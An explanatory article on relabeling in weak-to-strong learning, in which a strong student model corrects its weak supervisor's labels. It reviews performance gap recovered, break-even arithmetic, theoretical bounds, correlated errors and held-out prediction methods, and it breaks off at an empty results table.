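# Relabeling by the strong student: correcting weak supervision over one or more rounds

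## What it means for a student model to relabel its supervisor's data

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable machine-learning model (the *strong student*) trains on labels from a less capable source (the *weak supervisor*), which may be a smaller model or a person. The student has already learned from large amounts of text in pretraining, the first phase of its training, so it probably knows more about the task than the supervisor does. The supervisor's labels, called *weak labels*, are sometimes wrong, and the aim is for the student to become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Relabeling replaces a weak label with the student's own prediction where the student confidently disagrees, then trains the student again on the revised dataset.

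Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the problem its present form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were considering a future in which models write code too long and intricate for anyone to check, which would make the people who train those models weak supervisors. To run an experiment right away, they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

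### The set-up and its yardstick

The experiment uses three models. Researchers first finetune (further train) a small pretrained model on true labels for part of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor, and it labels the rest of the data. A large pretrained model, the student, then trains on those weak labels. A second copy of the large model trains on true labels for the same task, and its accuracy is the *ceiling*, a rough measure of how well the student could do with perfect supervision. The true labels are available only because the tasks are benchmarks with known answers, and nobody would have them in the situation the experiment simulates.

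A weak label is *hard* if it is a single class or answer, such as "correct", and *soft* if it is a probability, such as 0.62 that the answer is correct. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses soft labels for preferences, where each label is the supervisor's probability that one response to a prompt is better than another. Converting soft labels to hard ones loses information, since 0.51 and 0.99 become the same class. For a soft label q and a student prediction p, the usual training loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. A student that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore copy its supervisor, errors included, so a student can improve on its supervisor only by not fitting the labels exactly.

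Burns and colleagues measure that improvement by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of test questions, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones.

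PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain and is useful only alongside the three accuracies used to compute it. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on science questions with labels from two different supervisors, GPT-2 and a better, 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. PGR was nearly the same, 46% and 45%, though the student beat GPT-2 by 13.2 points and the Qwen supervisor by only 4.3. The ratio is also misleading when the supervisor and the ceiling are almost equally good. Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1537.5% and another of −1315.4%. In the first case, the student's gain over its supervisor was about fifteen times the gap between supervisor and ceiling, mostly because that gap was tiny.

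### What plain training on weak labels achieves

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used *naive finetuning* as their baseline, training the student on the weak labels unchanged. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification datasets, PGR exceeded 20% even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot responses people prefer, PGR was usually only about 10%.

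The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On test questions, they often agreed with their supervisors at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisors' own accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they share an error on at least 10% of the questions. Another sign of copying was that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during training, well before it had seen the whole dataset once. To measure the effect of this decline, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best point according to the true labels, which wouldn't be available in practice. This added 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and around 5 on reward modeling. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

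Later baselines on open models have been no better. Lang and colleagues got PGRs from about 0.04 to 0.46 with naive finetuning across three question-answering tasks and two supervisors. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that most baselines reached only about 0.2 on its testbeds. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached 0.23. A team of nine AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days, but they could submit to the test server without limit, so that figure is partly the result of selection among their submissions.

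*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a simple form of the current theoretical explanation for why a student copies only part of its supervisor's error. It covers squared error and a student that can represent only certain functions of its input. The supervisor's error has a part the student can represent, with mean square R, and a part it cannot, with mean square N, so the supervisor's total error is R + N. The student inherits R but not N, and adds an error A that it would make even with true labels, so its total error is R + A. It beats the supervisor exactly when N is larger than A. In a small worked example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending only on where the large errors lie.

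The derivation assumes a linear learner, and finetuning a whole language model is not linear. If the result still holds even roughly, the student will retain the label errors that were easy for it to learn. It will agree with the wrong labels in those cases, so comparing its predictions with the labels during relabeling will not reveal the errors.

### The relabeling loop

The case for going further than naive finetuning is short. If the labels are 70% accurate and the student trained on them is 80% accurate on new examples, then its predictions are on average better labels than the ones it was given. Put some of them into the dataset and the next student has better data to learn from. The basic procedure has five steps:

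1. **Train** the student on the weak labels.
2. **Predict** a label for every training example, with the student's confidence in it. These should preferably be *held-out predictions*, from a copy of the student that did not train on that example's weak label.
3. **Compare** each prediction with the stored label.
4. **Change** the labels that meet some rule, for instance those where the student gives another class a probability of at least 0.9.
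5. **Retrain** a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the changed dataset.

One pass through the list is a *round*. The procedure can end there, or the newly trained student can supply the predictions for another.

For example, Lang and colleagues use a science dataset that includes the question "Which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated?" with the proposed answer "cancer". The task is to judge whether this answer is correct, which it is. Suppose the weak supervisor gives it a probability of 0.35, so that the hard weak label is "incorrect". The student trains on thousands of such labels, most of them right, and a copy trained without this example gives "correct" a probability of 0.96. This prediction differs from the weak label and exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the stored label becomes "correct" (or 0.96, in a scheme with soft labels). The example pushed the student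 toward rejecting a correct answer in the first training run, but in the second it pushes the student toward accepting that answer and may help on related questions about cells.

The same five steps can also make a label worse. Another item in the set asks what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, with the proposed answer "acid snow". Suppose that this time the weak supervisor rightly labels the answer incorrect, but the student is confident that it is correct. The loop replaces the right label with a wrong one, and nothing in steps 1 to 5 distinguishes this case from the earlier one. Whether relabeling helps depends on the *precision of the changes*, the share of changed labels for which the new label is right and the old one was wrong.

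Two alternatives to relabeling are dropping a suspect example and giving it less weight. Dropping it removes the wrong label but also the input, so the student learns nothing from that question. Giving it less weight keeps the wrong label in the data but reduces its effect on training. Relabeling is riskier than either, because mistakenly changing a correct label adds a new error, while dropping or down-weighting that example would only lose some training signal.

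Wen and colleagues' agents devised methods of all these kinds on the chat-preference data. One kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representations (PGR 0.75). Another sharply reduced the weight of examples where a signal from the student's internals contradicted the weak label (0.93). A third replaced the weak labels with probabilities computed from the weak label and the student's prediction (0.78). I would not rank the three operations on these numbers, because each method also uses other techniques. The relabeling method is the one Anthropic tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where its half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model's own preferences, which were too faint on that data to correct much.

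### Where the idea comes from

Training a model on its own predictions is much older than weak-to-strong learning. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied it to unlabeled images. The network predicts a class for each image and is trained as if the most probable class were the true one. With 600 labeled handwritten digits and a large pool of unlabeled ones, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Pseudo-labels in this sense are given to images that have no label, so they don't replace a supervisor's labels.

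*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lets a model partly overrule the labels it is given. Every example has a label, but some labels may be wrong, so the model trains on a mixture, β × (given label) + (1 − β) × (the model's current prediction). Suppose β = 0.8 and a digit is labeled "3", but the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1. In the soft version of the method, the training target becomes 0.82 for "3" and 0.18 for "8". The hard version first rounds the prediction to a single class, which gives targets of 0.8 and 0.2. The method recomputes the mixture at every training step and never changes the stored labels, so it is as much an ancestor of the auxiliary confidence loss as of relabeling. The paper warns that too much skepticism about the labels risks producing a "delusional agent".

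The mixture's weakness is that it applies the same β to every example. *L2B* (2022) argues that a fixed weight does not stop the network from fitting wrong labels and can lead to poor corrections. The loop that stores a relabeled dataset and retrains on it also appeared early. *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* (2015) trained a face-recognition network on a large, badly labeled collection of photographs, used it to relabel the collection, retrained, and then went over the original labels again with the retrained network.

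Weak-to-strong work differs from much of the earlier work on noisy labels in two ways. The student can use knowledge from pretraining, as well as the labels' consistency with one another, to judge whether a label is wrong. The errors are also harder to correct. Much of the older literature studied labels flipped at random, which have no pattern to learn, but a weak supervisor repeatedly gets particular kinds of question wrong, and a capable student can learn that pattern.

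The word "bootstrapping" causes confusion because it has two meanings in this history. Reed and colleagues use it for mixing a model's own predictions into its training targets. They took the name partly from a 1995 method by David Yarowsky, in which a classifier starts from a few labeled examples and extends its own training data. Burns and colleagues use it for a chain of models in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, ending with the strong student. This helped on chess puzzles, only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on reward modeling. No model in such a chain corrects the labels it trained on and trains on them again, so the chain is not relabeling in the sense used here.

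### Who decides on a change

Relabeling schemes differ most in whether the student alone determines when a label changes or the supervisor can block the change.

In the scheme of Lang and colleagues, a classifier built on the student estimates the probability that the student can answer a given question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student's own label goes into the training data. The estimate was 99.6% for the cancer question and 13.4% for the acid snow question, so this scheme would leave the second label to the supervisor. The supervisor plays no part in the decision, but true labels influence it indirectly, because the classifier has to learn from other datasets with known answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes a softer family of methods, which show the strong model some weakly labeled examples and then draw a new label from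 it. These methods use the weak labels as evidence, so the new label can differ from the supervisor's.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) give the supervisor a veto over the student's proposed labels. The supervisor sees the old answer beside the student's proposal and picks one. In their study with human workers, someone asked to explain "random forest" had described an unmapped forest in nature. The student proposed an explanation of the machine-learning method, and a worker accepted it. When Ye and colleagues skipped this comparison step and swapped in a share of the student's answers each round, performance got worse.

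That result favors the veto, at least for written answers, but it may not carry over to classification. Judging two explanations side by side is easier than writing one, so the worker's second look added new information. A supervisor that has already labeled an answer "incorrect" has in effect compared the only two options, and asking it again will mostly return the same label unless it gets more time or help. The veto also blocks good changes that the supervisor cannot recognize as good, and those changes are the reason to use a stronger student.

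## When a disagreement means the weak label is wrong

If the student alone decides which labels to change, its disagreement with a label is the main sign that the label is wrong. With two classes, the share of disagreements in which the label is wrong follows exactly from the accuracy of the weak labels, the accuracy of the student and how often the two disagree.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the accuracy of the weak labels, *s* the accuracy of the student's held-out predictions on the same examples, and *d* the share of examples on which prediction and label disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which it is the student. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements:

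s − a = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

Solving for q gives

q = 1/2 + (s − a)/(2d)

Changing every disputed label therefore helps exactly when the student is more accurate than the supervisor. Likewise, changing any group of disputed labels helps if the student is right on more than half of them.

Take 1,000 examples with a = 0.75, s = 0.80 and d = 0.15. Then q = 0.5 + 0.05/0.30 = 0.667, and the examples divide like this:

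| | Weak label right | Weak label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 700 | 100 |
| Student wrong | 50 | 150 |

Changing all 150 disputed labels corrects 100 and makes the other 50 wrong, which leaves 800 correct labels, or 80.0%. This equals the student's accuracy, because changing every disputed label replaces the weak labels with the student's predictions.

Now suppose we change only the 75 labels on which the student is most confident, and it is right on 85% of those. On average this corrects 63.75 labels and spoils 11.25, so accuracy rises to 80.25%. That is only a quarter of a point better than changing every disputed label, but it takes half as many changes and adds about 11 new errors instead of 50. In the 75 disagreements left alone, the student is right only 48% of the time, just under break-even. The confidence thresholds discussed later are meant to find this kind of split.

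Even a perfect choice of which disagreements to accept would only reach 85% accuracy, or (a + s + d)/2 in general, because the student predicts the same wrong label for the remaining 150 examples.

If the student's and supervisor's accuracies stay the same, the more often they disagree, the less likely the student is to be right in each disagreement. With the same 5-point gap, the student is right in every disagreement at d = 0.05 but in only 56% of them at d = 0.40. Perfect selection between their labels could then reach 97.5% accuracy, so selection matters most when student and supervisor disagree often.

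Only d can be measured without true labels. Estimating a and s requires a sample of examples with known answers, and when d is small, a small error in the difference between a and s becomes a large error in q. A more direct way to estimate q is to check a random sample of the disagreements.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the student and the weak label can disagree and both be wrong. Replacing every disputed label with the student's prediction still gives accuracy s, but s, a and d no longer determine how often the student is right when the two disagree.

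If the three rates stay the same but neither answer is right on 70 of the 150 disagreements, the student must be right on 65 and the weak label on 15, since the difference has to be 50. The precision of the changes is then only 43%, but changing all 150 labels still raises accuracy by 5 points. Relabeling helps whenever it corrects more labels than it spoils, so when both answers can be wrong, the student doesn't have to be right on more than half of the disagreements.

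If the student's probabilities are reliable, and for one example it gives its top class 0.40 and the weak label's class 0.10, switching to the top class raises expected accuracy even though the new label is probably wrong. Storing the new label for training still carries a risk, because when both labels are wrong, the switch leaves accuracy unchanged but can replace scattered errors with a consistent one that the next student learns more easily.

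### Why a student can disagree correctly with labels it learned from

Useful disagreement arises when the wrong labels are harder for the student to fit than the right ones.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with movie reviews. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and leaves it unlabeled if the counts are equal. The rule would label a favorable review negative if it praised an actor for playing "a horrible man". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, in which case it learns nothing else.

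By contrast, a pretrained sentence representation places this review close to other favorable ones, most of which have the right label. A student that trains a simple classifier on this representation can't call the review negative without also calling many of its neighbors negative. Fitting the one wrong label would mean misclassifying several correctly labeled reviews, so the student calls the review positive. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call this result *pseudolabel correction*, meaning that the student makes fewer errors than the labels it trained on.

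*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) derives three other routes to the same result in simple models. Two use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the first, the student can compensate for a supervisor that fitted noise because its penalty was too light. In the second, the student can have a penalty better suited to the task. In the third, which is nonlinear, the student learns the task's easy features from its supervisor and takes the hard ones from its own pretraining.

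None of these routes filters out every error. In the linear regression studied in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the supervisor's error passes to the student in full in the directions the student has learned, and the student suppresses the error elsewhere. This agrees with Li and Cai's split between errors that a student can represent and errors that it can't. The student's correct disagreements with the weak labels come from errors it can't represent.

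### The expansion bound

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn the argument about neighbors into an inequality. Within one true class, α is the share of weakly labeled examples that have the wrong label, and it must be below one half. The correctly labeled examples are *good* and the rest are *bad*. Each example has neighbors, such as its paraphrases, and the student is *robust* at an example if it gives the same answer on the example and all its neighbors.

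The central assumption is *expansion*: any large enough set of good examples must have many bad neighbors. In symbols, for every set U of good examples with P(U | good) > q₀,

P(N(U) | bad) > c · P(U | good)

Here N(U) is the set of neighbors of examples in U, q₀ is the size above which the condition applies, and c measures the strength of the expansion. With c = 0.5, a set containing 80% of the good examples must have more than 40% of the bad ones among its neighbors. The theorem requires this only when U is the set of examples on which some available student would be both right and robust.

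A student that is right and robust on most of the good examples must also be right on their bad neighbors, against the labels it saw there. This leads to the bound

student error ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)] · r + m + α(1 − 3c/2)

where r is the share of examples at which the student is not robust and m is the share on which it disagrees with the weak labels. The theorem has two further conditions: q₀ must be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the share of examples with either a disagreement or a lack of robustness must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

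The bound guarantees correction when its right-hand side is less than α. If the student is robust everywhere, this means m < 1.5cα, so the student has to fit the labels fairly well. It can't do this by copying every label, because it would then give different answers on good examples and their bad neighbors, and r would be large. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors, but assumes a stricter form of expansion.

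To test the theory, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan trained linear classifiers on SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence encoder, using IMDb reviews labeled by the "incredible"/"horrible" rule. They generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and with GPT-4. Finding the set with the weakest expansion is computationally intractable, so they trained students on many samples and took the lowest c they found. This search can miss a worse set, which would make c too high and the bound too optimistic. The search also needs true labels, so the bound is more useful for explaining correction than for predicting it on a new dataset.

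Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training ...*, computed the same bound for a very different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brain. Their supervisor was the Segment Anything Model, a general image-segmentation system, and their student was a specialized network that could use eight image channels instead of two. They hand-annotated 100 training tiles to measure the errors.

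| Examples | Expansion c | Weak-label error α | Disagreement m | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive reviews | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Cell nuclei | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

For the reviews, the bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, and the disagreement and student error are each the worst of five training runs. The bound is below the rule's error on negative reviews, where the student corrected the labels, and above it on positive reviews, where the student ended up slightly worse than the rule. It is encouraging that the theory separates the two classes correctly, but this is only one dataset and one crude supervisor.

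The cell result is weaker support than it first appears, because the bound of 0.32 is well above the supervisor's error of 0.19. The student could have made the labels much worse and still satisfied the bound. Bai and colleagues describe the bound as reasonably close to an observed error of 0.17, but in their table 0.17 is the student's disagreement with the supervisor, and the student's true error is 0.16. The evidence of correction is the direct comparison with the hand annotations, which shows that the student's error is 3 points lower than the supervisor's.

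The review figures also show why the break-even rule should be applied to groups as well as to the whole dataset. As a rough calculation, suppose the figures came from a single run and the two classes were equally common. The student would be right on 56% of all disagreements, which passes the test. But its changes from negative to positive would be right about 84% of the time, and its changes from positive to negative only about 38%. Accepting only the changes to positive would be much better than accepting them all.

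### Why misfit does not justify changing every label

A simpler-looking rule comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024): the student's gain over its supervisor is about equal to its disagreement with the supervisor. They call this disagreement the *misfit*. Their basic theorem is

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where each term is a mean squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

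The theorem concerns regression, in which the model predicts a number, and it makes three assumptions about the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a linear last layer on top of a fixed representation.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole distribution of inputs, and not just on a finite sample.

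The student is then the supervisor's projection onto the set, which is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which shrink as the representation improves and the sample grows. In synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit matched closely.

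The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't show that more disagreement is better or that the student's answer should replace the supervisor's whenever they disagree. Suppose that two inputs both have the true value 1, the supervisor labels them 1 and 3, and the student can only give the same answer to both. The student's best fit is 2. The supervisor's mean squared error is 2, the student's is 1 and the misfit is 1, as the theorem predicts. But the supervisor labeled the first input correctly, and relabeling would replace that label with a wrong one.

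Relabeling everything would also bring no further gain in this setting. The student's predictions already come from a function it can learn, so a new student trained on them would reproduce them exactly. The gain that the theorem describes comes from the original training run.

In two-class problems, the gain in accuracy equals the disagreement rate only if the student is right every time it disagrees with the weak label. In the worked example above, the disagreement rate was 15% and the gain was 5 points.

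The assumption that the student can represent the truth also matters a lot. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unknown truth differs. For one of the supervisors, the misfit is 1 in both cases, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabeled data would distinguish the two cases. A large misfit may mean that the student has filtered out the supervisor's errors, or that it can't represent part of the truth.

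### Errors that produce no disagreement

Relabeling can correct a wrong weak label only if the student disagrees with it. Burns and colleagues found high agreement between student and supervisor under naive finetuning, which limits how many errors relabeling could have corrected there. In the notation above, 1 − d was often greater than a. In those cases there were fewer disagreements than supervisor errors, so some errors would have remained even if relabeling had used the student's label for every disagreement.

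The limit was looser for larger students. Burns and colleagues found that these students copied fewer of the errors, even though they had more capacity to imitate and trained without early stopping. The trend was especially strong on questions that the supervisor got wrong, and it appeared in both accuracy and cross-entropy, the training loss. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when finetuning data is limited. In further experiments with artificial supervisors, students performed better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

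This helps relabeling, since it means that stronger students expose more of the supervisor's mistakes. But it may not carry over to human supervisors. A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, whereas the students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how much of a problem imitation will be.

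*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a direct measure of how much models' errors overlap that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate on two-class questions already agree on 82% of them. CAPA is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), calculated from the models' probabilities. It is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike.

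Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained them on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.35, but still statistically significant. The similarity measure, CAPA, can be computed before any weak-to-strong training.

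They also examined which errors the students kept. For this they compared each student with a copy of the same strong model trained on true labels:

- **The supervisor was wrong and the copy with true labels was right.** The student was right on 71.9% of these questions. On the other 28.1% it gave the wrong answer, although the strong model was capable of the right one.
- **The supervisor was right and the copy with true labels was wrong.** The student was right on 42.2% of these questions, so it had learned something from the supervisor that training on true labels had not brought out.

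The first result measures the errors that relabeling would miss, because in a two-class task a student and supervisor that are both wrong give the same label. The figure may make the students look better than they usually would, because Goel and colleagues trained them with a loss that encourages confident disagreement. Plain training on weak labels would probably leave more shared errors. The second result shows the risk of changing labels too freely. On the remaining 57.8% of those questions, the student disagreed with a supervisor that was right, so relabeling would have replaced correct labels with wrong ones and lost knowledge that the student lacked.

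Models that were never trained on each other's labels also often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. With more answer options, then, more joint errors show up as disagreements, but the student's answer is also wrong in those cases, so switching to it doesn't correct the label.

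Errors overlap more among better models. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers and architectures, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. Replacing a poor supervisor with a more capable one therefore reduces the number of wrong labels, but the student is likely to share a larger fraction of those that remain.

The overlap in errors nevertheless varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair, it measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. In the pair with the highest share, nearly half of these cases would produce no disagreement, so the choice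 of supervisor can matter as much as the rule for changing labels.

Asking more models does not reliably find the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often in the minority, and a relabeling scheme that trusted the consensus would then have kept the wrong label.

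## Getting predictions from the student that do not copy the weak labels

The break-even rule uses the student's accuracy on held-out examples. On examples it trained on, the student's answer partly copies the weak label. Ye and colleagues note that, for written answers, finetuned students beat their training data on new prompts, but on a prompt from the training set they are likely to repeat mistakes they have imitated or memorized. Relabeling with predictions on training examples therefore largely compares the weak labels with themselves.

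The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this loses. The held-out column repeats the previous section's 1,000 examples, of which 750 have correct weak labels. The in-sample column assumes the student has trained on those same examples long enough to fit most of their labels.

| | Held-out | In-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 150 | 30 |
| Student right, label wrong | 100 | 20 |
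| Label right, student wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong labels where the two agree | 150 of 850 (17.6%) | 230 of 970 (23.7%) |
| Accuracy after changing every disputed label | 80% | 76% |

The student is right in two thirds of the disagreements in both columns, so a spot check of the disagreements would not reveal the problem. The columns differ in the agreements. A weak label picked at random has a 25% chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 17.6% if a held-out prediction agrees with the label, but only to 23.7% if an in-sample prediction does. The student's confidence doesn't help much either, because a student that has fitted a wrong label may also give it a high probability.

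### Holding examples out

Ye and colleagues split the dataset into halves, finetune one copy of the student on each half, and use each copy to label the half it did not train on. This *cross-labeling* supplies the proposed answers in iterative label refinement, their multi-round method. Two runs on half the data take about as much compute as one run on all of it, so a round with cross-labeling needs roughly twice the training of a round without it. Each copy learns from only half the labels, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate than a student trained on the full set.

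K-fold prediction reduces that loss by splitting the data into more parts. Each of K copies trains on all parts but one, or (K − 1)/K of the data, and predicts the labels of the part left out. Together the copies take as much compute as K − 1 full training runs, which is one run for two halves, four for five parts and nine for ten. Ye and colleagues suggest more than two splits as future work. The copies may differ in confidence, in which case a threshold of 0.9 would be stricter for some parts of the data than for others. With any number of parts, paraphrases of the same question need to stay in the same part, because otherwise a copy will have trained on a near-duplicate of an example it has to label.

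Holding examples out prevents the student from copying individual labels, but not from learning the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor marks every answer containing a double negative as incorrect. Both halves of the data contain that pattern, so each copy of the student can learn it from its own half and apply it to the other. Learning such errors probably explains the early fall in test accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed, because memorizing individual labels would not by itself make a student repeat the supervisor's errors on new questions.

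An early checkpoint, a copy of the student saved partway through training, may reproduce fewer of the weak supervisor's errors. It requires no extra training, but someone has to choose when to save it, ideally after the student has learned the task but before it has learned the supervisor's errors. Without true labels, there is no direct way to find the best moment. A checkpoint is also only partly held out, because it has already trained on some of the examples. If the student's prediction on each batch is instead recorded during the first pass, just before training on that batch, every prediction is held out, though the earliest ones come from a student that has barely started learning.

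### Asking the base model

The strong model before any finetuning has seen none of the weak labels, so it can't copy them. Querying it takes a written instruction and one prediction per example, which makes it the cheapest source after the early checkpoint. (The same predictions provide a label-free baseline for checking a claimed gain.)

A base model queried without the weak labels relies on its own interpretation of the task, which may differ from the intended one. Suppose a grading scheme counts a physics answer without units as wrong, and the instruction doesn't mention this. The base model will confidently disagree with the weak label on every such answer, and relabeling would remove the rule from the labels. Leaving out the weak labels avoids their errors but also loses the information they contain about the task.

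### In-context refinement

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by putting a few weakly labeled examples in the prompt. Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, unobserved ways of answering such as a persona or a style of explanation. For a given prompt, the model in effect picks a concept and answers accordingly. The strong model already has the right concept but doesn't use it often enough, while the supervisor uses it but answers less well.

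In the simplest version, the answers are numbers. The strong model uses concept k with probability α_k, and its answer to an input x is then β_k·x plus random noise of variance σ². The target model always uses the right concept, whose vector is β\*. The supervisor either uses a distorted vector β_w in place of β\* or adds extra noise of variance σ′² to the right answer. The concept vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, and β_w is orthogonal to all of them except β\*.

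Finetuning on a biased supervisor's labels doesn't recover β\* in this model. On average, the finetuned model ends up at

γβ_w + (1 − γ)β̄

where β̄ is the strong model's average vector before finetuning and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far finetuning moves it toward the supervisor. Both ingredients are biased, and mixing them doesn't remove the bias. For example, suppose there are two equally likely concepts and β_w is a vector of length one whose overlap with β\* is 0.6. The supervisor's squared distance from β\* is then 0.8 and the strong model's is 0.5. The best possible mixture gets it down to 0.4, and more data won't reduce it further.

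The alternative procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a few weakly labeled examples.
2. For each remaining question, build a prompt from those examples followed by the question, leaving out that question's own weak label.
3. Sample a new answer from the strong model.
4. Finetune the strong model on the questions with their new answers.

Somerstep and colleagues use the example of teaching a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon-7B, answered in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the voice and correctly named Paul Newman. It could not copy "John Wayne" because that label wasn't in its prompt.

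In the theory, the examples change the weights on the concepts by Bayes's rule. The new weight on concept k is proportional to

α_k · exp[−Σⱼ (y′ⱼ − β_k·xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and y′ⱼ is the weak label of example j. A concept that fits the weak labels badly loses weight quickly. With m examples in the prompt, n relabeled questions and inputs of dimension d, the student's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is, up to a constant, at most

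dσ²/n + Σ (α_k/α\*) e^(−mρ)

where α\* is the strong model's original probability of using the right concept and the sum runs over the wrong ones. For a biased supervisor, ρ = (β\*·β_w)²/36σ², and for a noisy one, ρ = 1/[16(σ² + σ′²)]. More relabeled questions shrink the first term and more examples in the prompt shrink the second. A biased supervisor with half the overlap needs four times as many examples for the same effect.

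The bound assumes that the strong model treats the examples in its prompt as independent draws, which Somerstep and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

### How well refinement worked

The strong models in the experiments were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. For the pirate task, Somerstep and colleagues collected weak answers from four small models to 100 questions and put five examples in each prompt. GPT-4o then scored the finetuned models from 1 to 10 for content and for style on two sets of 100 test questions.

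They compared refinement with two other methods. One was a bootstrapping chain like that of Burns and colleagues, with GPT-3.5-Turbo between the weak model and GPT-4o-mini. The other gave GPT-4o-mini each training question twice, once with the weak answer and once with its own. This was a rough stand-in for the auxiliary confidence loss, which they couldn't implement without access to the model's weights. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, GPT-4o-mini got these scores (content / style):

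| Weak supervisor | Refinement | Chain | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
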